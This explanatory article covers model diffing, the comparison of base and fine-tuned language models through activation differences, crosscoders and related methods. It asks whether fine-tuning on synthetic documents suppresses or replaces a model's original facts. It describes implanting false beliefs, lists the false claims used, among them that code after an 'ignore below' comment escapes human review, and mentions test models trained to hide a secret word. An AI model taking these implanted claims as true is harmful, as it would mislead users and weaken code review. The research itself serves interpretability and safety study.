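# Comparing base and fine-tuned language models, and restoring the answers that fine-tuning changed

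## What fine-tuning changes and what it means to restore an answer

A language model is a neural network that computes which word is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, and they or others can then train it further on a smaller, more selective set. This further training, called fine-tuning, can change the model's answers to factual questions. Researchers can compare the model's internal workings before and after fine-tuning, and can intervene in the fine-tuned model to see whether an earlier answer comes back. Sometimes the answer comes back because the model still had the earlier knowledge, but the intervention may also have put the answer there itself.

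Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. Somebody then fine-tunes it on texts that treat Sydney as the capital, and it starts answering "Sydney". The base model is the model before this fine-tuning, even if its developers had already trained it to chat. The fine-tuned model is the model after it, and "Canberra" is the original answer. The fine-tuned model may have lost the fact that Canberra is the capital, or it may still contain the fact without outputting it.

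### From a question to a word

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model computes at a given layer and token is an activation. The residual stream is the running vector at each token to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write it as a sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

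h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector and h_ℓ is its vector after ℓ layers. The attention part of a layer (Attn) moves information between tokens, so "Australia" can influence the vectors at the end of the question. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately and often retrieves facts. Because each layer adds to the vector, an older term that favours Canberra may still be in the sum if fine-tuning contributes a new term that favours Sydney.

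The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. They change only when the model is trained, whereas activations differ from prompt to prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Diff Mining* (2026), which describes a method for comparing base and fine-tuned models through these scores, defines a logit as a "pre-softmax score". The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

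### What the training does

During fine-tuning, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make the training texts more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. To save computing resources, many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, an addition of rank 16 is the product of a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method can reduce the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

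Researchers often use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to make a model treat a false claim as true. A second language model writes many documents that take the claim for granted, and the model under study trains on them as if they were ordinary text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. A language model then proposes types of document and specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them. For the Sydney claim, these might include a news report on a vote in the Sydney parliament and a school history of why the colonies chose Sydney. Slocum and colleagues train a LoRA on 40,000 such documents, each with a tag in front, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tags and web pages, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions.

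The claims in these experiments range from trivial to political. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses, among others, false tips for baking cake and the false claim that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban. Anthropic also uses SDF outside such experiments, to train its Claude models on documents consistent with the written principles it has set for them.

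### Two models that both answer "Sydney"

Suppose the base model gives "Canberra" a logit of 8 and "Sydney" a logit of 5. The table compares this model with two that fine-tuning might have produced.

| Model | Logit for Canberra | Logit for Sydney | Answer | Odds between the two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 5 | Canberra | about 20 to 1 for Canberra |
| Fine-tuned, old answer suppressed | 7 | 10 | Sydney | about 20 to 1 for Sydney |
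| Fine-tuned, old answer replaced | 3 | 10 | Sydney | about 1,100 to 1 for Sydney |

The suppression hypothesis is that the original belief is intact but something blocks its expression, while the replacement hypothesis is that a new belief has replaced it. Both fine-tuned models answer "Sydney", so we can't tell them apart by their top-scoring word for this question.

The logits are a clue to whether the fact is blocked or lost, but they can't settle the question. A strong enough block could push "Canberra" down to 3 while leaving the fact intact. A model that had lost the fact might still give "Canberra" a 7, because it is a well-known Australian city whose name often appears near the word "capital". The numbers in the table only illustrate the two hypotheses.

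A model that fails questions about a fact can still retain some trace of its training on that fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they trained each fact by repeating the same statement, the final model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. They then examined 54 cases in which the model failed every test question about a fact. Training on the fact had originally raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. This is a trace of the sentence, and it falls well short of showing that the model could still use the fact. The model had also learned these facts through fine-tuning, whereas a model learns about Canberra from its original training.

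Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, come closer to a mechanism for suppression. They trained a model on invented biographies of two groups of people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people whose attributes overlapped only with those of the second group. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered during further fine-tuning even though the first group's biographies never reappeared, and then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simplified two-layer network and used it to find the cause. Early in fine-tuning, the internal vectors for all the old facts shift together in a direction that favours the new answers, but keep their positions relative to one another. Even when recall is at its lowest, the network still ranks the right answer highest for most old facts if the other group's answers are excluded.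 The later decline comes from accumulated changes specific to each fact, which, unlike the shared shift, destroy information.

So one round of fine-tuning can both hide facts and erase them. But the new biographies were about other people, so they didn't teach the model a different answer to a question it could already answer, as the Sydney documents do. Training directly against "Canberra" should be more likely to alter the fact itself, but the biography results can't show how often that happens.

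### Belief, and the mixed case

For these questions, a model believes that Canberra is the capital if it answers, infers and acts as though it were. Philosophers dispute whether this pattern is enough for belief, but experiments can test for it, and it covers far more than a single reply. Slocum and colleagues, for instance, implanted the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They asked the model about cakes, but they also asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate the maintenance budget of bakeries, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Similarly, a fine-tuned model that believed Sydney was the capital would send a visitor there to watch a parliamentary debate, even if nobody had mentioned capitals.

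When belief is treated as a pattern across tasks, it can be mixed, with the model using the old fact in some tasks and the new one in others. Slocum and colleagues found a mixed case when they trained a model on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when given a text that asserted the same law and asked what was wrong with it, the model identified the law as false. They also found that SDF generally implants plausible claims more firmly than claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. The Sydney claim is probably closer to the second kind, so a fine-tuned model might plan the trip to Sydney but correct the same error in someone else's essay. Whether such a model kept the old belief has no single yes-or-no answer, because it depends on the task.

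### Removing and adding a direction

Researchers usually intervene in a running model by changing its activations along a direction, which is a unit vector v in activation space that they take to represent a feature or behaviour. A common way to find this vector, described by Barez and colleagues, is to average the activations over prompts that show a behaviour, subtract the average over prompts that do not, and scale the result to length 1.

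Ablation removes the component of an activation h along v:

h ← h − (h·v)v

Steering adds a multiple α of v:

h ← h + αv

For an activation with only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the direction v = (1, 0), the product h·v is 3, so ablation gives (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4). Steering with α = −2 gives (3, 4) − (2, 0) = (1, 4). Ablation always brings the component along v to zero, while steering shifts every activation by the same amount. For the activation (−1, 4), ablation again gives (0, 4), but the same steering gives (−3, 4), which moves the component along v further from zero.

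A restoration is an intervention on the fine-tuned model that makes it give the original answer again. Suppose that in the suppressed model the fine-tuning works through a single direction, which lowers the logit of "Canberra" by 1 and raises that of "Sydney" by 5. Ablating this direction returns the logits from 7 and 10 to 8 and 5, and the model answers "Canberra". If the researcher found the direction without using the original answer, the answer must have come from the model. In the replaced model, the logits are 3 and 10. Steering along a direction that adds 8 to the logit of "Canberra" changes them to 11 and 10, and the model again answers "Canberra". But here the steering supplied the answer, because it would have the same effect on a model that had never held any fact about Australia's capital.

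The steering in this example is an answer-bearing intervention, meaning that it contains information about the original answer and so could supply it. Many cases are less obvious. Detaching a LoRA, for instance, brings back "Canberra" every time because the frozen base weights are still there, which shows only that somebody kept a copy of the base model. The more an intervention itself supplies the answer, the less a restoration shows that the original belief survived. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that steering can change a behaviour by routes that have little to do with how the model normally produces it. They accept successful steering as evidence that a direction influences the behaviour, but not as an explanation of the behaviour.

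### Where model diffing came from

Researchers must find the direction that carries a change before they can ablate it. This is a main use of model diffing, which compares a base model's internals with those of its fine-tuned version. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Clarity team at OpenAI in 2018, and *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) gave an early public description of it. The term spread after the note by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who applied crosscoders, dictionaries of features trained on two models at once, to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a variant on ten specially altered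 models, including some trained on synthetic false facts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include comparing what two models write without examining their internals.

The reasons for studying the change instead of the whole model are largely practical. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) point out that fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training and aims at narrower changes, so its effects should be easier to understand than the full network. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning can mask a model's abilities in a way that is easy to reverse. If that were also true of facts, we could look in the difference between the two models for whatever stops the fine-tuned model from answering "Canberra".

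## Comparing average activations before and after fine-tuning

The simplest way to compare the internals of two models is to run both on the same text and subtract their activations. For a text x, the activation difference at layer ℓ and token position p is

δ_ℓ,p(x) = h^ft_ℓ,p(x) − h^base_ℓ,p(x)

where h^ft comes from the fine-tuned model and h^base from the base model. The subtraction is meaningful because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a direction usually stands for much the same thing in both models. The researcher then averages the differences over many texts, separately for each layer and position.

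Averaging the changes in activations keeps whatever fine-tuning adds on every text and cancels much of what varies. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and fine-tuning changes them by (2, 3), (2, −1) and (2, −2) on three texts. The average change is (2, 0), so the constant shift in the first number remains and the changes in the second cancel out.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025, revised March 2026), Minder, Dumas and colleagues made this comparison at the middle layer, averaging over 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and using only the first five tokens of each. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, translates the average difference into words and also uses it for steering. The difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though five tokens barely establish what a text is about. After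 training on false baking tips, for instance, the difference at the first token translated into words such as "Cake" and "Culinary".

### The models and their false facts

The experiments cover 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts through SDF. Others had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, on number sequences that gave the model a preference for cats, or on a guessing game in which the model hides a secret word. For each false fact, Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or roughly 20 million tokens in all. The five sets of documents made these claims:

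- In August 2022, Kansas voters approved a constitutional amendment removing protections for abortion rights, by 52% to 48%. (They actually rejected it.)
- Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, using butter straight from the freezer and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
- An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration voted 12–0 to recommend the drug Relyvrio for ALS, a fatal nerve disease.
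- Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air, which makes it stronger over the centuries.
- Programmers widely accept the comment "ignore below" in code, and human reviewers usually skip whatever follows it.

An experiment on restoring original answers needs claims that contradict a definite answer from the base model. The Kansas claim does this if the base model could correctly state the result of the vote. The claim about Roman concrete may not, because the base model might never have had a definite answer about concrete and methane.

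Minder and colleagues measured how far a model had adopted a false fact with a False Fact Alignment (FFA) score, the average of three tests. The first is a multiple-choice question with a true and a false option. The second is an open question, where another language model classifies the reply as fitting the true or the false version, and ambiguous replies are discarded. In the third, the model is given descriptions of both versions of the world and reasons about which is more likely to be true.

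An average like this can hide an inconsistent belief. A model that favors the false fact 90%, 90% and 30% of the time on the three tests averages 70%, the same as a model that scores 70% on each. The first model repeats the claim when asked but usually rejects it when the true fact is shown alongside it. A high FFA score also doesn't show whether fine-tuning suppressed the original belief or replaced it.

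### Turning the difference into words

An activation difference is a list of thousands of numbers, so the researcher needs a way to read it. The logit lens treats the difference as if it were the model's final vector:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(δ̄))

Here δ̄ is the average difference, norm is the model's last rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. The reading is the set of tokens with the highest probabilities.

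Patchscope uses the model itself to translate the difference into tokens. Minder and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats words in pairs, "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. At the middle layer, they replaced the activation of the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever that activation represents. The results depended on the example words, so the researchers used three sets of examples and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all three. They also tried 30 scaling factors, and a language model chose the one that produced the most coherent group of tokens.

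Choosing token lists for coherence favours ones that look meaningful, so the results need a baseline. When Patchscope was applied to the difference in average activations, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning at the best of the five positions. Average activations from the base model or the fine-tuned model alone generally gave far fewer relevant tokens. The logit lens showed the same pattern more weakly. A language model also judged relevance. Replacing it with two others changed the percentages, but the difference still gave clearly more relevant tokens than either model alone.

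The logit lens ignores what later layers do with a shift in the middle of the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying the difference δ̄ by a matrix J_ℓ, which estimates how a shift at layer ℓ changes the final residual stream. Applying the logit lens to J_ℓδ̄ then gives the words that the shift would eventually promote, even if it doesn't yet resemble them.

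### Steering and the interpretability agent

Minder and colleagues also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the average difference to its activations at every token it generated. They searched for the greatest steering strength that kept at least eight of ten replies coherent. The 20 prompts were unrelated to the fine-tuning documents; one asked for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Steering made the replies much more similar to those documents in subject and format.

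An agent built on GPT-5 tested how much can be learned from the word lists and steered replies. It had to use them to work out what the fine-tuning was for, and it could also ask the base and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. For comparison, a black-box agent received ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts and could ask questions, but had no access to the activation differences. A grader that knew the true answer scored each conclusion from 1 to 5.

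| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Activation differences clearly helped the agent more than 45 extra questions did. But for the false facts, a grade of 2 requires only the rough topic. For a model fine-tuned on the Sydney documents, "Australian politics" would probably be enough. Higher grades require particular claims from the documents, and no grade requires the agent to say what the model believed before fine-tuning.

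The team found another sign that the average difference mostly represents a topic. When they added it to the base model in initial experiments, the model began writing scientific-looking documents about cake baking, but without false tips such as setting the oven to 450°F. They described this informally in an online reply to a reader's question and gave no numbers, so the result is tentative.

### Whether the shift helps the model predict its training data

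Within each of these training sets, every document is about the same subject. A model can predict such documents better if it is always biased towards their subject, so Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. They tested this by undoing the shift and measuring the loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token.

For the test, they ran both models on the same text. At each token they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along the average difference, using the corresponding part from the base model:

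h̃ = P h^base + (I − P) h^ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P keeps the component along δ̄, and I − P keeps everything else. If δ̄ points along the first of two coordinates, combining a fine-tuned activation of (5, 4) with a base activation of (2, 3) gives (2, 4). Ablation would give (0, 4), which could be a value neither model normally produces.

In all three models tested, the replacement raised the loss on the false-fact documents, so the shift helped the models predict them. On ordinary web text, the replacement lowered the loss for a Qwen3 and a Llama 3.2 model, as expected from overfitting. The result for Gemma 3 was ambiguous because the loss rose slightly, but about as much as it did for comparison directions taken from differences between random pairs of base-model activations. These comparison directions generally had effects close to zero.

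A shift that is the same on every text can also change how a model answers questions. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that act on conclusions they could only have drawn from facts scattered through their fine-tuning data. Their paper, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many published cases the LoRA essentially adds one constant vector that steers the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch produced the same kind of generalisation. Minder and colleagues' test measured only prediction, however, and we can't tell from a change in loss whether a model would again answer that Kansas voters rejected the amendment.

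### Mixing in unrelated text

If the constant shift comes from training on a single subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this on three small models with the Kansas, baking and drug-approval claims, adding up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to the 40,000 false-fact documents. Even 4,000 added texts substantially reduced the trace. With 40,000 added texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting, and with 80,000, steering had little more effect than in the baselines.

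The added texts also weakened belief in the false fact, though the effect varied by model. In Llama 3.2 1B, only 4,000 added texts were enough to remove the readable trace, but the FFA score fell as well. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the trace faded more gradually and the false belief weakened considerably less. Training on fewer false-fact documents also reduced both the trace and the belief.

The results for Qwen and Gemma suggest that a model can keep a false fact with little of the constant shift, and so that the shift and the new belief are at least partly separate effects of training. This matters for restoration because removing the shift might stop a model from leaning towards cakes in every conversation without changing its answer that cakes bake at 450°F. Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe, which already mixes in one web page per document, should produce models that have the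 false belief but little of the shift.

The trace also depends on how narrow the training is. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace when they compared models before and after general chat training. But a narrow final stage of training can still be detected when the comparison also includes a much larger change. When they compared a model from before its chat training with one that had gone through both chat training and SDF, the agent identified the false-fact training about as well as it had earlier.

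Comparing outputs on each text separately is more robust to mixing. *Diff Mining* subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's at every position and counts how often each token is among those with the largest increases. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio, from no added text to two web texts per document, and the agent's grades were also higher. The Activation Difference Lens needs a strong signal to remain after averaging, while *Diff Mining* can also detect small increases for unlikely tokens. In a model with false facts about both cakes and code comments, a version of *Diff Mining* that groups tokens that appear together largely separated the two subjects. It also produced a group made almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

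### Why the average omits the original answer

The difference on any text can be split into a constant part and a part that depends on the text:

δ(x) = b + r(x)

Averaging over unrelated texts gives b plus the average of r(x). For the Sydney model, b might represent a general lean towards Australian politics. The change that stops the model answering "Canberra" to one question would be in r(x), and would appear only on texts that raise that question. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation by −10 along a direction that favours "Canberra", but only on one text in 10,000. That movement averages to −0.001, while a constant shift of 2 towards Australian politics still averages to 2. The first five tokens of a web text will almost never contain a question about Australia's capital, so the measured average will probably not include even the −0.001.

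The methods for interpreting a difference add to the problem because they list only what has increased. *Diff Mining* could in principle detect a fall in the logit of "Canberra", since the logit difference would be negative, but its counting step keeps only the largest increases.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses known subtractions to show how strong this tendency can be. A model trained to describe activations in ordinary language was given sums such as king − man + woman, computed from the activations for each word. At the position of the word itself, the descriptions named the expected result, here "queen", in 80–87% of attempts. They often named the added words too, but almost never the subtracted one. These were words within a single model, so the result is only suggestive for facts that fine-tuning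 has displaced. Still, it means a description could leave out "Canberra" even if the subtraction had put it in the difference.

A researcher could reverse the subtraction, subtracting the fine-tuned activations from the base activations, so that whatever fine-tuning removed would appear as an addition. This helps only if the difference contains the answer that fine-tuning displaced, which requires a text that raises the question.

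### The difference on a single question

When both models are run on "What is the capital of Australia?", the difference in their activations includes r(x) for that question. This difference could reflect both how far "Canberra" fell and how far "Sydney" rose. In the earlier example with invented logits, "Sydney" gained 5 in both fine-tuned models, but "Canberra" lost 1 in the suppressed model and 5 in the replaced one. An average over unrelated text would not show this contrast.

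Token position also matters. Blasi Núñez and colleagues computed differences on individual prompts for models trained to hide a secret word, and their descriptions recovered the word for most of them. The most informative positions came before the user's message. A model's activations there don't depend on what the user goes on to ask, so they can show the general effect of the training but nothing specific to the question. To see what happened to "Canberra", a researcher has to look at the tokens in the question or after it.

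The difference for a question can't be computed from the fine-tuned model alone. The researcher has to run the base model on the same question, and the activations from that run are the ones that lead to "Canberra". Subtracting the whole difference from the fine-tuned activation simply returns the base activation:

h^ft − (h^ft − h^base) = h^base

An intervention that does this is answer-bearing, as is copying the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model. Computing the average over unrelated texts also requires the base model, but that average contains almost no information about Australia's capital. If removing that average made the fine-tuned model answer "Canberra" again, the answer would almost certainly have come from the fine-tuned model's own weights.

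## Crosscoders and autoencoders trained on two models

The difference between the two models' activations is a single vector that mixes all the changes. A crosscoder tries to separate them by splitting the activations of both models into many features and learning how much each feature contributes to each model. A researcher can then look for one feature that carries the new answer and another that carries the old one.

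### Sparse autoencoders

Crosscoders build on the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions for one model. Researchers use such dictionaries because a model seems to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, with only a few of those concepts present in any one text. An encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

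f_j = ReLU(e_j·h + b_j)

ĥ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b

The vector e_j detects feature j, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The vector d_j is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces the error between h and ĥ while keeping most feature strengths at zero. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, with only about a hundred active on a given token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

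### One code, two decoders

A crosscoder takes a pair of activations, one from each model reading the same text. It computes a single list of feature strengths from the pair, then uses two decoders to reconstruct the two activations:

f_j(x) = ReLU(e_j^base·h^base(x) + e_j^ft·h^ft(x) + b_j)

ĥ^base(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^base + b^base

ĥ^ft(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^ft + b^ft

Each feature therefore has one strength on a text but two decoder vectors. The original version minimises this loss:

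L = ½‖h^base − ĥ^base‖ + ½‖h^ft − ĥ^ft‖ + μ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature in proportion to the feature's strength and the combined length of its decoder vectors. The number μ sets the weight of this penalty.

If a feature helps to reconstruct only one of the models, training should shrink its decoder vector for the other model towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this on a scale from 0 to 1:

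ρ_j = ½ [ (‖d_j^ft‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^ft‖, ‖d_j^base‖) + 1 ]

Here are three invented features for the Sydney model:

| Feature | Base vector length | Fine-tuned vector length | ρ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Shared |
| Canberra as the seat of government | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Base-only |
| Parliament in Sydney | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | Fine-tuned-only |

Suppose the Australia, Canberra and Sydney features have strengths 3, 2 and 2 on some text. Leaving out the constant terms, the base model's reconstruction is 3 times its Australia vector plus 2 times its Canberra vector. The fine-tuned model's reconstruction is 3 times its own Australia vector plus 2 times its Sydney vector. If fine-tuning had only weakened the Canberra feature, leaving it a vector of length 0.4 in the fine-tuned model, ρ would be 0.2.

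Lindsey and colleagues used these lengths in the 2024 note that introduced crosscoders. The features appeared to fall into three distinct groups, and a base vector of length zero seemed to indicate a concept that fine-tuning had added.

### Features that only look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a zero can also come from the L1 penalty. It compared the base Gemma 2 2B with the version fine-tuned for chat, and identified two ways in which a concept present in both models can look new in the chat model.

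In complete shrinkage, training removes the base decoder vector even though the base model uses the concept weakly. This happens because the penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, the crosscoder's penalty is 1 + 0.1, and shortening the second vector by 0.01 reduces it by 0.01. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the two activations joined end to end would penalise √(1² + 0.1²), which the same change reduces by only about 0.001. If the reduction in the crosscoder's penalty outweighs the loss in accuracy, the short vector shrinks to zero, and the base model's weak use of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

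In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept has strength 2 and both decoder vectors have length 1. A single shared feature has a sparsity penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature have a combined penalty of 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1), which is also 4. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss is the same whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or two separate ones.

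Either artefact could mislead someone looking for an original answer. Decoupling could make an intact fact look as if a new one had replaced it. Complete shrinkage could make a weakened fact look erased, because the loss is symmetric between the two models and can shrink the fine-tuned vector as well as the base vector. Minder and colleagues focused on features that looked new, so we don't know how often features that look lost are artefacts.

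They detect both problems with a method called latent scaling. For a feature that looks new, they take its fine-tuned decoder vector d and ask what multiple β of the feature best fits some target in each model:

β = Σ_i f(x_i) (d·y_i) / (‖d‖² Σ_i f(x_i)²)

The test for shrinkage uses as its target y_i the part of the activation on text x_i that the other features fail to reconstruct. Suppose d has length 1, the feature has strengths 1 and 2 on two texts, and the base model's unexplained activations have components 0.5 and 1 along d. Then β is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / (1 + 4) = 0.5. If the same calculation gives 1 for the fine-tuned model, the ratio is 0.5, and the base model uses this supposedly new concept at half strength. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model. The test for decoupling uses the reconstruction as its target, because a high ratio then means that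 other features already supply the concept to the base model.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that seemed to be new in the fine-tuned model. Most failed the combined test, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions. Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs of features, one base-only and one fine-tuned-only, whose decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

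### Replacing the penalty

To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active. For a batch of n texts, it multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors and keeps only the n × k largest results. With k = 100, a text activates 100 features on average, but some activate more than others. Short vectors no longer incur a direct penalty, which reduces shrinkage. Decoupling becomes wasteful because a split concept uses up two of the allowed active features instead of one.

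Minder and colleagues trained both versions with 73,728 features on activations from the middle layer. The two dictionaries divided up very differently (features with intermediate values of ρ are left out):

| Crosscoder | Base-only (ρ up to 0.1) | Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | Fine-tuned-only (0.9 and above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |
| BatchTopK | 5 | 62,373 | 134 |

Most of the 134 fine-tuned-only features in the BatchTopK version passed the latent scaling test. For a fairer comparison with the L1 version, Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms. More of these passed than in the L1 version at every threshold they tried. They found the same pattern in two Llama 3 models.

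They then tested whether these features affect the model's output. They took base activations, added the fine-tuned decoder vectors of selected features at their usual strengths, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the output with that of the unmodified chat model using KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms cut the divergence by 50% on the first nine tokens measured, while adding the other half cut it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the relative norm did not predict which features had more effect, and the lower-ranked half cut the divergence slightly more on those tokens. When the L1 features were ranked by latent scaling instead, the reduction was nearly as large as BatchTopK's.

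With either crosscoder, using every feature in the dictionary cut the divergence by 78% on the early tokens but by only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part they did reconstruct. So the model could still contain a fact that the dictionary lacks.

This experiment moved base activations towards the chat model, the opposite direction from a restoration, but it does show that BatchTopK features can have real effects. One of the new features responded to harmful requests, and another to users stating false information. When the team steered the chat model with the harmful-request feature and asked how to make cheese, the model refused at first but eventually described the process. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned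 during fine-tuning from an old concept that the model now uses in new situations. For a changed answer, this distinction is much of the difference between replacement and suppression.

### Why narrow changes are easy to miss

BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. BatchTopK selects it over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0, but only in the fine-tuned model. Chat training changes a model broadly enough that some features specific to the fine-tuned model are selected anyway. Fine-tuning on one false claim causes a small change that matters on few texts, so a dictionary can reconstruct both models well without representing the change.

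In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) describe a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into features only for model A, features only for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A has no decoder vector for B, so training does not push it to represent concepts the models share. They tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives.

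The paper's main experiments compared models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In preliminary tests, the method had trouble isolating features when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. The paper also warns that finding a feature only in Qwen doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept. Similarly, if a feature for Canberra appeared only in the base model, the fine-tuned model would lack that representation but might still represent the fact in another way.

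### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder specifically for narrow fine-tuning. It keeps the usual reconstruction error and BatchTopK but changes the training in three ways.

The first is an extra term in the loss, which measures how well the features predict the difference between the two activations:

L_δ = ‖δ − (D^ft − D^base) z‖²

Here δ is the activation difference, z is the list of feature strengths, and D^ft and D^base are matrices of decoder vectors. Suppose a fine-tuned activation of length 100 differs from the base activation by a vector of length 2. If the crosscoder ignores this difference, the ordinary reconstruction error barely changes, but the squared error in the new term is 4, and the crosscoder can reduce it only by representing the difference.

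Shared features could also account for the difference, so Kassem and colleagues set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and exclude them from the new term, which leaves the other 80% to account for it. More shared features than other features can be active at once, since the shared ones describe most of what is in any text.

The third change is in the training texts. Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on every prompt and its reply. The replies bring out differences that might never come up in ordinary web text. For example, if a prompt about holidays in Australia led the Sydney model to recommend a tour of the Sydney parliament, the crosscoder would be trained on the two models' differing activations for that sentence. These texts made up about 20 million of some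 200 million training tokens. By default, the rest included the fine-tuning documents, along with web and chat text.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. Six were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, with a Llama and a Qwen version of each. One hid the secret word "gold", one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, and two had learned the false claims about Kansas and cake baking. For each model, they steered with the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms and read the texts that activated those features most.

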